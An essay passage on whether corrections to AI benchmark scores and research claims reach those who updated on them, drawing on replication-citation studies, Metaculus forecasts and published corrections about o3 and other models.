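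In November, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped find vaults, hollow protein structures previously known from animals and plants, in bacteria and viruses. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, said it was hard to separate Claude's contribution from that of the company's large resources, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas thought the real advance was the laboratory tests, because earlier studies had hinted at such proteins in bacteria. Qubit also reports that Anthropic admits Claude sometimes proposed useless ideas.

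### Do corrections reach the people who changed their minds?

A correction should change a belief in proportion to the evidence it removes. Suppose someone thinks fast AI progress is 50% likely, and that o3's score of 25% on FrontierMath is three times as likely if progress is fast as if it isn't. The score would raise their estimate to 75%. If the score is then corrected to 10%, which they think is only 1.5 times as likely if progress is fast, their estimate should fall to 60%, still above the original 50%. Someone who never hears about the correction would stay at 75%.

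The best-known evidence on whether researchers hear of corrections comes from outside AI. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy used three projects that had repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and general social science. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated. The gap didn't shrink after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the failed results mentioned the failure. The university's press release misreported the difference as "153 times more" citations, and that error also spread.

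The study can't show that unreliable results attract citations because they are unreliable. The study's authors favour the explanation that a surprising claim may be both more interesting and more likely to be wrong. The average is also sensitive to a few papers that receive most of the citations. The citation gap was largest among 21 papers from *Nature* and *Science*, of which only eight failed to replicate. A failed replication can also be mistaken, and an author who cites a paper without mentioning its failed replication may be citing it for its method.

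An independent study gives some support to the finding that corrections have little effect. In 2022 the sociologist Paul von Hippel compared citations to 98 psychology papers before and after other researchers tried to replicate them. A failed replication reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original papers also cited the replication.

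There seems to be no comparable study of AI papers, or of whether forecasters reverse their revisions after a correction. The psychology results may not apply to AI, because AI researchers often try a method themselves and may find out that it doesn't work without reading a correction. But a benchmark score can keep appearing in articles and slides long after the conditions it was measured under have changed.

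Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier in the weeks after OpenAI presented o3, then moved later again by August 2025. The later shift would fit forecasters losing some of their excitement after the April tests. But DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 came out in the same months, so these readings can't isolate the effect of a correction. Daily forecasts around the day Epoch AI published its o3 score would be better evidence. METR's March 2026 correction of its time horizons would allow another test, since it changed the estimates without a new model release.

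In some cases, corrections reach the people who need them. TNW admitted that its coverage of GPT-6 Astra had repeated an unfair comparison. ARC Prize added a notice to the top of its December article on o3 to tell readers that the released model was different. The notice reaches people who open the original page, but not those who saw the 87.5% score in a screenshot or heard it in a talk.
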